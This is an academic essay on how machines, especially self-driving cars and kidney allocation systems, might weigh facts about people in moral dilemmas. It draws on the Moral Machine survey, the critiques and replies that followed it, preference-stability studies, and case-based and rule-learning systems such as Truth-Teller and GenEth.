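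The argument about rigid rules is strong because exceptions multiply quickly, but the argument about learning is less secure. Children learn that a rescue differs from a dare partly by living among people who admire rescues and scold them for dares. Guarini's network had no comparable experience, since it was given only short cases about Jack and Jill. A language model, however, is trained on a vast amount of human writing about dares, rescues, blame and gratitude, and from this it has learned, without being told, that running into the road means something different when it is done to pull a child out of traffic.

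Some evidence suggests that current models can do part of what Graff describes. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) found that eight models named much the same morally relevant features in a case when the researchers added irrelevant material. They warn that stable answers are necessary for moral sensitivity but do not prove it, since a model could give the same bland list every time. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is more sceptical, and attributes models' responses to context largely to the wording of a case. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models can learn moral concepts from text without being explicitly taught them, but that these concepts can be brittle and biased.

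These findings make it hard to claim that machines can't be built to respond to details that no rule covers. They do not establish that any model does this well enough to choose between A and B. The models read descriptions that already stated the relevant facts, whereas a car would have to work out from a few moving shapes that B was helping a child. Naming a relevant fact is also easier than giving it the right weight.

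Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes a broader argument against machines that infer their principles from the bottom up. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Passamonti argues that moral reasoning runs into this *halting problem* and is therefore beyond such machines. But even if no method can answer every question of some kind, a machine may still be able to answer the ones it actually meets. A car can also stop calculating when its time runs out and take the best option found so far, much as people do.

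Language models also complicate the theoretical dispute. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that particularists must hold that no finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to the right verdict. In his view, this leaves them unable to explain what it means for a fact to count in favour of something. A trained model is a finite formula with billions of numbers in it. If a model ever judged every case correctly, particularists of this kind would be wrong. But generalists could do little with the formula, because nobody could read it or teach it to a child. It would not be surveyable in Guarini's sense, and a court investigating B's death could not check the car's decision against it.

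### Two machines built on the same theory

Even designers who agreed completely about morality might build cars that treat B differently. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a philosophy dissertation about building moral machines, describes four steps between a theory and a working machine. The designers must interpret the theory, decide how it should guide choices, turn this into an algorithm, and make the algorithm work in a particular environment. Their choices at each step can change what the machine does. An ethicist who can help interpret the theory may not understand the algorithm, and an engineer who understands the algorithm may not be able to interpret the theory.

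Philosophers usually discuss whether moral principles suit human adults, who have roughly the same abilities. Stenseke thinks particularism has a further lesson for builders, because machines differ far more in what they can perceive and do, how much time and memory they have, and who else is around them. A car that cannot detect a child behind a parked van will treat B's rescue as a prank, whatever moral theory its designers hold.

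Small technical choices can matter as much as the theory. One is the *learning rate*, which determines how much a system changes its numbers after each example. If it is too high, the system may swing wildly between answers, and if it is too low, the system may learn very slowly or settle on a poor solution. Stenseke reports learning this while building simulated agents meant to acquire virtues. Two manufacturers could therefore train cars on the same verdicts about dares and rescues and still get different decisions in a case neither had tested.

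He once hoped to develop a benchmark for comparing moral machines, but came to think that machines built for different environments have too little in common. Without a benchmark, case-by-case judgement is especially hard to test. An inspector can test whether a car ignores age by changing only the age of the people involved. To test whether a car judges each case well, the inspector would need many test cases and the right answer to each.

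### The claim to be judged as an individual

Lawyers discuss a similar issue when people complain that an official or a computer treated them as a statistic. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), calls the ideal behind this complaint *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can serve this ideal, because systems that learn from data generalise from earlier cases. The German Ethics Commission took a similar view of drivers' moral judgement.

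The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is the American rule that then made airline pilots retire at 60, which grounded many who could still fly safely. Testing each pilot would also rely on a generalisation, even though it looks fairer, because it assumes that a pilot's result predicts how they will perform in the air. For Schauer, the choice is usually between coarser and finer generalisations. A coarse one can be better if examiners are unreliable or testing is expensive, and a clear rule also makes decisions predictable.

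His argument applies to human judges as much as to machines. Someone who holds the dare against B relies on a general belief that people who accept dares could have refused. Dancy accepts that experienced judges also learn from earlier cases, though he thinks those cases show how a fact might matter rather than how it must. A human judge still has an advantage, because B can tell the judge something that nobody thought to put on a form. This is a good reason to have a person review a hospital's decision about a scarce treatment if there is time, but it does not help B in the road, where the car has to steer before anyone can hear B's side.

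In "We Are All Different" (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives a less demanding account. He argues that using statistics about people is compatible with treating them as individuals, provided the decision-maker uses all the relevant information reasonably available. A car that can detect only that B is running might treat B as an individual by using that fact, but a hospital that ignored the records on its own computers would not be treating its patients as individuals. This account conflicts with exclusion rules. If age is relevant and easy to detect, a car that ignores it fails to treat A and B as individuals in this sense, even if ignoring it is the best way to respect their equal worth.

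### Finer groups

A designer might hope to treat each person individually just by adding facts about them. Germany has about 84 million people, and ten yes-or-no facts would divide them into 1,024 groups, each with about 82,000 people if the groups were equal. Using 27 facts would create about 134 million possible groups, more than there are people, so many people would be the only member of their group.

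But putting B in a group of one does not help the system make a prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to know B's chance of surviving an operation. If no earlier patient matches B on all 27 facts, the hospital must estimate that chance from patients who differ from B in some respects, and decide which differences to disregard. More facts may make the estimate more accurate, but it will always depend on what happened to other people.

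Facts about conduct are different in one respect. If B ran into the road to save a child, B's claim to protection depends on what B did, and it would be just as strong if most people who run into roads were showing off. Judging B by what most such people do would wrong B in a way that using survival rates would not, because it would blame B for other people's behaviour. The car may still need statistics to work out what B was doing, since a prankster could have made the same movement. If it does recognise the rescue, it should give the same protection to anyone else who runs out for the same reason in the same circumstances. In that sense, even a perfectly informed decision treats B as a member of a group, the people who did what B did.

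## What the public wants machines to take into account

Philosophers disagree about the relevance of almost every fact in the case of A and B, and carmakers cannot wait for them to agree. Some researchers have therefore asked the public. Public opinion matters because anyone who crosses a road might one day be in B's place, and because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose priorities they find repugnant. But the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, especially on whether they let people answer that a fact should make no difference.

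### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, with no option to leave the choice to chance.

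Each group had between one and five characters, chosen from a cast of twenty that included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors judged thirteen dilemmas at a time. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two each for species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In every dilemma the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

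Because the attributes are combined at random, researchers can measure the effect of each one separately. Suppose that the children are crossing on green and the old people on red in half of the dilemmas about age, and that the signals are reversed in the other half. Visitors spare the children 90 per cent of the time in the first half and 60 per cent in the second. On average, children survive 75 per cent of the time and old people 25 per cent, a difference of 0.50. The same answers also show the effect of the signal. People on green survive 90 per cent of the time in the first half and 40 per cent in the second. Their average is 65 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for people on red, a difference of 0.30. Statisticians call such a difference the *average marginal component effect* of an attribute.

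Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the effects for all nine attributes.

| Whom visitors tended to spare | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 0.58 |
| More people rather than fewer | 0.51 |
| The young rather than the old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally rather than illegally | 0.35 |
| People of higher rather than lower social status | 0.35 |
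| The fit rather than the less fit | 0.16 |
| Women rather than men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever would survive if the car stayed on course | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.49 means that when young and old were on opposite sides, the young survived about three times in four. You can't tell from this how many people favour the young, because the figure would be the same if 49 per cent of visitors always spared the young and everyone else chose at random. An average can also hide the interactions that particularists care about. If visitors held crossing on red strongly against adults (an effect of 0.70) and not at all against children, and the two kinds of case were equally common, the average would be 0.35.

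A person's social status affected respondents' choices as much as whether that person obeyed the signal. If a designer used these averages as weights, the car would protect an executive over a homeless person as strongly as it would protect someone crossing on green over someone crossing on red.

The effect for crossing illegally is also odd given the arguments about fault. Visitors seem to have held the offence itself against the pedestrians crossing on red, although the danger came from the car's failed brakes. On Kauppinen's account, these pedestrians would not be liable to bear the danger, because they had not created it.

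The characters also included doctors and criminals, mainly to make the dilemmas less repetitive. Visitors spared a lone doctor more often than an ordinary adult, and a lone criminal less often than a dog. They spared only the cat less often than the criminal. The last two facts about B, the surgeon's job and the old conviction, therefore sway people who have to choose somebody, even if it seems absurd for a car to act on them.

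### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

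The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people more than others did, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The three clusters differed little in how they treated pedestrians who cross illegally, but respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare them, perhaps because people there are more used to seeing others obey the rules.

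Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. A carmaker that adjusted its cars to local opinion would therefore give poor people the least protection where the gap between rich and poor is widest. Awad and colleagues do not recommend this, but they say that manufacturers and lawmakers should at least know what people prefer. They also say that a government that gives children no special status should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to spare someone older.

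Visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. They were probably younger and more interested in technology than the general population. Awad and colleagues reply that the results fit cultural differences already known from other surveys, which would be surprising if the sample were badly distorted. They also concede that their dilemmas presented every outcome and every fact about the characters as certain, and no real car could have that certainty.

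### A third answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine who thought that sex should make no difference still had to choose whether to kill the men or the women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine had produced a preference for unequal treatment by offering no equal option. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matched to each population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They asked about eight attributes, one at a time, as general policies. For example, should self-driving cars kill men to save women, or kill women to save men? About half the participants could choose only between those two answers, while the others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

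When people had to choose which of two groups to save, 87.7 per cent chose women over men, 96.1 per cent chose children over elderly people and 99.6 per cent chose the larger group. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so for men and women and 77.3 per cent did so for children and elderly people, with only 22.2 per cent still wanting to save children first. However, 60.0 per cent still preferred to save the larger group.

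Bigman and Gray gave people no basis for choosing except sex, and 87.7 per cent saved women. The Moral Machine found a small effect of 0.12, which corresponds to women surviving about 56 per cent of the time, but its men and women also differed in other ways, such as whether the car had to swerve to spare them, and visitors could decide on those grounds. The two results are consistent if nearly everyone is willing to use sex to break a tie but gives it little weight when anything else is at stake.

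In the second study, 843 Americans could choose a reworded third answer, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most still chose it for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). Obeying the law was the only feature of the people themselves that a majority wanted the car to use, with 53.1 per cent preferring to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

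In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on structural features, such as how many people were on each path, while the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car won by 89.9 per cent. However, the study did not offer the personal features separately, so someone who wanted a car to consider age but ignore sex and status could not choose one.

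Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wants cars to take race into account. This is a good reason to distrust forced choices as instructions for designers, though they may still be good evidence of bias.

### The reply and the sliders

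In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine team pointed out that two of the answers in Bigman and Gray's first study used the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound harmless. An equally accurate wording would have been that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray changed the wording for their second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age it fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. Some of the drop may be due to the second study's different and less representative sample.

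The team also published data they had held back. After their thirteen decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute, and set how much it should matter. The midpoint meant that it should not matter. Each slider started roughly where the visitor's own choices implied. The data come from the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page.

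| Feature | Chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second study | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | Treat equally |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Treat equally |
| Social status | 84.7% | Treat equally |
| Age | 61.1% | Favour the young |
| Obeying the law | Under 47% | Favour the law-abiding |
| Number of people | 17.9% | Favour the larger group |

The two methods give similar results for most of the table. When people can say which factors should matter, they want cars to consider the number of lives and ignore sex, fitness and status. The visitors' slider answers on status contradict their own earlier choices, and Awad and colleagues accept that those choices may have reflected a bias that the visitors would not want a car to act on.

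Age is still in dispute. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may have left the age slider on the side of the young because they did not want to contradict what they had just done. That could explain part of the result, but the same visitors were willing to contradict themselves about status. The safest reading is that people are divided over age and that a change of wording is enough to sway many of them. There is therefore no settled public opinion for a government to follow or defy when it excludes age, as Germany's does.

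Obeying the law is the only kind of conduct that either team asked about in this way. Neither asked whether a car should treat a person who threw a crate into the road differently from one who fainted at the kerb, although the case for considering conduct is much stronger there than when a pedestrian crosses on red.

It is also unclear what people meant by equal treatment. Paulo and colleagues note that it could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random. These have much the same result when the choice is between two individuals, but they differ when it is between one person and five, because a car that chose at random would kill the five half the time. In the first study 39.7 per cent of people wanted to treat larger and smaller groups equally, and it is hard to believe that so many had this in mind. Some participants may also have wanted someone else, such as a panel of experts,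 to decide.

Others may not have wanted the machine to make such a choice at all. In an earlier paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked whether it was acceptable for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the driver an average of 4.33 and the program 2.80. In similar studies about medicine and the military, the aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, though it weakened when the machine only gave advice. For people who feel this way, "treat them equally" may be the closest available answer to "don't choose".

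### Asking again

Surveys of this kind usually ask each question once, so a designer who relies on them assumes that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption using kidney patients instead of pedestrians. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw sixty pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second.

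One of the repeated pairs in the second study looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Overall, 63 per cent of choices went to A. The average participant gave their more usual answer 86 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who answered the same question twice would give different answers about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer in 10 to 18 per cent of controversial choices, but in at most 1 per cent of choices where one patient was clearly better placed. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

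People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness, since in the controversial pairs they took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice than over the others. The researchers also worked out how much weight each participant gave to each fact, and found that people were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Earlier work on trolley-style dilemmas, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, found that 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

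This matters less if a system only needs to learn broad priorities, because people answer the easy cases very consistently. But nobody needs a survey for those. Designers want guidance on the close cases, where a single answer is a poor guide to what the same person would say on another day. Someone whose answer changes may think the two patients have about equal claims, and a survey that makes them pick one doesn't record that.

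### How much people know about a case

Conflict between facts, rather than the number of facts, seems to make people's answers inconsistent. The evidence for this, from Boerstler and colleagues, is thin. The controversial pairs of patients in their second study differed in all five facts, but so did one of the pairs that people answered almost perfectly consistently. In that pair, nearly every fact favoured the same patient. A detailed description of a dilemma usually contains several facts that conflict.

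For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty Americans about their reasons. Participants imagined being community members of a hospital committee, much like the one in Seattle. They said which facts about patients should count, then decided three cases aloud. Nearly all named age as relevant without prompting, and nearly all ruled out race, sex, religion and sexual orientation. They disagreed about dependants, criminal records and past drinking. In the two cases everyone saw, they split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

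Participants often counted the same fact for different reasons. Some counted a long wait for a kidney because they thought it showed urgent need, some because they thought it measured how much a patient had suffered on dialysis, and others because they thought it was only fair to serve people in turn. They would make the same choices in most surveys, but they would disagree about a patient who had waited the longest, seven years, and was still doing well enough to need the kidney least urgently. Some participants asked about drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should answer for what they had done.

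Background information may also have affected how participants weighed time on the waiting list. The interviewers mentioned at the start that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants then treated waiting time as important only once it reached that range. Everyone heard the same background, so it is unclear what these four would have said without it. Six of the twenty participants said they were unsure of their decisions, some adding that more information might change them, and four changed opinions they had already expressed. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common any of this is in the population, but the interviews do show that a list of choices leaves out much of what people think.

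A direct test would describe the same two patients briefly to some participants and at length to others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, suggest experiments of this kind, in which people would get no information, some, a moderate amount or a great deal, but they had not fully tested these suggestions. It is therefore still largely unknown how much a fuller description of the same dilemma would change the public's answers.

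### Whether opinion should guide design

The philosopher John Harris thinks such surveys should not guide design at all. In a 2020 essay he called the Moral Machine useless and naive. Paulo and colleagues, who disagree with him, set out two main objections.

The first objection is that the law already restricts who may kill whom, and a poll cannot remove those restrictions. Harris cites an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors were charged with murder for killing and eating their cabin boy so that they and a third man could live. The court rejected necessity as a defence. Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in a sudden emergency, whereas lawmakers can write rules for cars in advance and, in a democracy, may consider what voters think. The case is a fair argument against letting a car drive onto a footpath to save its passengers, but it is less relevant to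 the choice between A and B, because the car will hit one of them whatever it does.

Harris's second objection is that a majority can be wrong. He compares the project to finding out whether the earth is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. He argues that public morality has developed slowly through history, art, argument and personal experience, and that a few seconds of clicking on cartoons cannot reveal it.

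This shows that a popular preference can be wrong, and the researchers did not claim otherwise. One of them, Jean-François Bonnefon, has written that there is nothing wrong with trusting specialists, but that citizens should have had a say when the specialists on the German ethics commission could not agree on whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several. The law that followed left the question largely to manufacturers, who surely have a weaker claim to settle it than the public does. Specialists can judge carelessly too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman studied professional philosophers and found no level of expertise that reduced the influence of the wording and order of the cases on their verdicts.

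Majority opinion is most dangerous when the majority decides against other people. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, older visitors also favoured the young, as Awad and colleagues found when they compared age groups among the nearly half a million visitors who gave details about themselves. The preference for high-status characters is much more suspect. Hardly any of the visitors can have been homeless, so the people who would have lost most from it were barely represented.

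### Correcting the answers first

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that people often judge badly, and propose to correct their judgements before using them. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They would use the answer people would give if they were informed, rational and impartial.

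Their example is a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would first ask the public and doctors which facts should influence such a decision and which should not. They would then present pairs of patients in which the accepted facts conflict, with the option of flipping a coin, and train a computer model to predict each person's choices. Finally, they would adjust the predictions for three kinds of error:

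- For ignorance, they would measure how people's choices change when they learn more.
- For confusion, they would compare choices between patients who differ in three, six or nine facts.
- For bias, they would hide the facts that people themselves say should not count, and look for any remaining influence of those facts.

Correcting for bias works well where people agree about what should not count. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured high-status characters when they had to choose, but then mostly set the status slider to equal treatment. Favouring high status was therefore a mistake by their own standard, and a designer can disregard that preference without imposing anyone else's values on them. The same method cannot settle how to treat age, because people disagree about whether favouring the young is a bias.

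Confusion is harder to correct for. Suppose someone gives great weight to a patient's ten children in some long descriptions, but ignores them in short descriptions and in long ones that include a conviction for child abuse. That person may be losing track of the facts or responding sensibly to how they combine. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two are difficult to tell apart. A particularist would worry that correcting for confusion removes the judgements that a simple rule cannot reproduce.

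Correcting for ignorance requires a decision about which information people ought to have. If the Seattle committee had learned more about each candidate's church work, it might have chosen differently, but few people would call those choices better informed in any way that matters. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would count new information only if it is relevant and people see it as relevant. That condition is sensible, but it requires somebody to decide which facts are morally relevant before the correction can begin. People disagree about whether dependants and criminal records are relevant, so anyone using the method must either take a side or accept a different answer for each person.

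The proposal is most convincing in its intended use, which is to advise the surgeon rather than replace him. The model would predict what he would say if he were rested and had read the charts. If its answer differed from his, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee. If the correction was wrong, he could ignore it. No one can overrule a car in the moment before a crash, so its makers would need much more confidence that the public would recognise the corrected answer as its own.

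## How a system can represent the people in a case

A machine can apply its designers' priorities to A and B only if it has some record of the two people, whether those priorities come from philosophers, lawmakers or the public. If a car's software stores each pedestrian only as a position, a speed and a size, it has nowhere to record that B threw the crate, even if everyone agrees that this matters. Researchers have tried fixed lists of weighted features, collections of earlier cases, and ordinary text that a language model reads.

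### Features and weights

The Moral Machine's dilemmas all use the same twenty characters, so they are easy to represent as lists of features. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used the Moral Machine data to model how visitors to the site choose.

Their model represents each possible outcome as a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers, with 24 entries. Most entries count the characters of one type whom the choice would save, so saving two old men puts a 2 in the entry for old men. Others record facts such as how many of the people saved were crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones then converts the 24 entries into 18 more abstract features, such as young, old, female and doctor. A girl, for instance, adds one to "young" and one to "female". Boys count as young too, so what the model learns from choices about girls also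 affects its predictions about boys.

Each feature has a weight, which represents how much a visitor values it. The *utility* of an outcome is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by its weight. If *U* is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course, the probability that the visitor chooses to swerve is 1 / (1 + e^−*U*), which is 50 per cent when the two utilities are equal.

Suppose the car will hit A unless it swerves into B. A is a girl crossing on green, and B is an old man crossing on red. With only five features and invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

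| Feature | Weight | Swerve (saves A) | Stay (saves B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Young | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing on red | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility | | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The difference is 2.0, so this visitor would have an 88 per cent chance of saving A. If A had crossed on red and B on green, the utilities would be 1.3 and 0.7, and the chance would fall to 65 per cent.

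The table also gives an old man crossing on red a value of 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0, so saving a hundred such men would be no better than saving none. A designer could choose these weights without believing that, and might notice the implication only after testing a case with a crowd.

Adding up features also discards the information about which person has which feature. If a girl and an old man are on the same path and one of them crossed on red, the totals are the same whichever of them it was. This did not matter in the Moral Machine, where everyone in a group faced the same signal, but on a real street a system could count the old man's offence against the girl. The vector also has no entry for why someone ran into the road or who pushed whom. Designers can add entries, but the system then needs more weights.

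### Weights for one person and for a group

Thirteen dilemmas per visitor are too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, are scattered around the group's averages. The estimate of each visitor's weights starts from those averages and moves towards the weights that best fit that visitor's answers. Statisticians call this a *hierarchical Bayesian* model.

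As a simplified example, suppose the group's average weight for youth is 0.8, and the estimate from one visitor's answers alone is 0.2. If the variance from noise in so few answers is three times the variance between people in the group, the best estimate of the visitor's weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. A group that values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too, so answers about one help estimate the weight of the other.

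Kim and colleagues tested the model on data from 10,000 visitors, fitting it to each person's first eight decisions and predicting the other five. Its predictions improved steadily as the number of visitors in the sample rose from 4 to 128. A version that treated every visitor separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. The model also fitted how long people took to decide. In 22,451 judgements by American visitors, people tended to answer more slowly when the model put the probability of swerving near 50 per cent.

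Deciding what a car should do takes more than predicting what one visitor would choose. Somebody also has to combine the visitors' weights, which Kim and colleagues left to other researchers. Suppose 60 per cent of people give age no weight and the other 40 per cent give it a weight of 1. Averaging gives age a weight of 0.4, which nobody holds, while a majority vote gives it none. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing such a procedure is itself a moral decision, as is deciding who takes part and how to measure their judgements. They are clearly right in this example, because the procedure determines whether age counts.

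### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. A *kidney exchange* lets such pairs trade donors, sometimes in a ring of three or more. A computer searches for the set of trades that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested a way of using people's moral judgements to break the ties.

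The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four facts about patients that a kidney allocation policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age came up 80 times as a fact that should count, behaviour affecting health 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependants came up only 18 times and criminal records 9, so the researchers kept the top three. They acknowledge that an open question can miss facts people would accept if asked directly, and that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it.

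Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These traits made eight profiles, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness was chosen in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, while the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer was chosen in 6.4 per cent.

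The researchers converted these choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which people choose a profile with score *p* over one with score *q* with probability *p* / (*p* + *q*). The most popular profile scored 1, and an otherwise identical profile with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the first over the second 1 / 1.236 = 81 per cent of the time.

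Because each profile had its own score, the researchers didn't have to assume that a profile's score is the sum of separate scores for each fact. This was practical only because there were few profiles. Ten yes-or-no facts would produce 523,776 pairs of profiles, too many for anyone to judge.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants without using the scores, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. If a patient can trade with either of two others, the scores can determine which, but a ring of three is always chosen over a ring of two. Freedman and colleagues put the number of transplants first because they had never asked participants to compare different numbers of patients. Without this rule, one patient with the top profile would outweigh four who had cancer in remission, whose scores add up to 0.945.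 An 81 per cent preference for one patient over another is not evidence that saving her is worth more than saving four patients like the other.

In simulations covering five years of daily matching, about 61.7 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the scores were used. All eight profiles did about equally well without the scores, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The scores mainly affected patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, made almost no difference. Designers who use scores only to break ties therefore need to get the ranking right but can worry much less about the exact numbers.

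Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores for real patients. One reason for caution is that a score does not record why people gave it. A low score for heavy drinkers could reflect medical risk or blame, so it does not determine what priority to give a patient who stopped drinking years ago.

### Comparing earlier cases

Reasons and relationships are easier to store in a case than in a list of features. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes Truth-Teller, a program that compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. For each dilemma, the program stores who must decide, who would hear the truth, who else the decision affects, and the reasons for each option. It also stores how these people are related, using about eighty types of relationship, such as lawyer and client. Each reason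 has labels for who benefits, how much is at stake, and whether it is altruistic and based on a principle.

In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit. The program matches the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the other teams' right to have the rules followed, because it classifies both as matters of fairness. Fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case, since clients place special trust in their lawyers. Terry also has a separate reason to be honest, which is to set an example for the children. The program prints the arguments on both sides and doesn't choose between them.

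McLaren later built SIROCCO, a program that searches for principles and past cases relevant to a new case in engineering ethics (*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, 2003). The principles are so abstract that they are hard to apply directly. But when an ethics board decides a case, it usually links a principle to particular facts, and these links show what the principle means in practice. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the US has had such a board since 1954, and it has issued more than 650 opinions. Given a new case, SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and precedents better than a version without the links, and better than a program that searched the full text.

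A car could similarly compare B with people in earlier cases. But if B ran out after a dog, it isn't obvious whether the dare or the rescue is the closer precedent. A collection of precedents therefore still needs something like weights, though they may be harder to find there than in a list of features.

### Rules drawn from cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to make such priorities explicit in *GenEth* (2014), which describes a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on cases into a rule. The ethicist describes two possible actions by how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, then says which is better.

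In one example, a car can take control from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores 2 points better on keeping to the speed limit, but 2 points worse on each of respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing harm. The ethicist says the car should leave the driver alone. In a second example, the driver is going much too fast for no apparent reason. Taking control scores 4 points better on the speed limit and 2 points worse on autonomy, with no difference in harm, and the ethicist says the car should take over.

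The program starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to its alternative. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until no action the ethicist judged worse satisfies the rule. If this also excludes an action the ethicist judged better, the program adds a separate clause to cover it. Six driving cases produced a rule with five clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on the speed limit and at most 1 point worse on preventing harm. The car may therefore override the second driver but not the one on the way to hospital.

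If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then add a duty or allow finer degrees of an existing one. Suppose the record says only that B ran into the road, and the ethicist protects B in the rescue but not in the dare. The verdicts contradict each other because the record omits why B ran. A designer can therefore start with a few facts and add more only when a verdict requires them.

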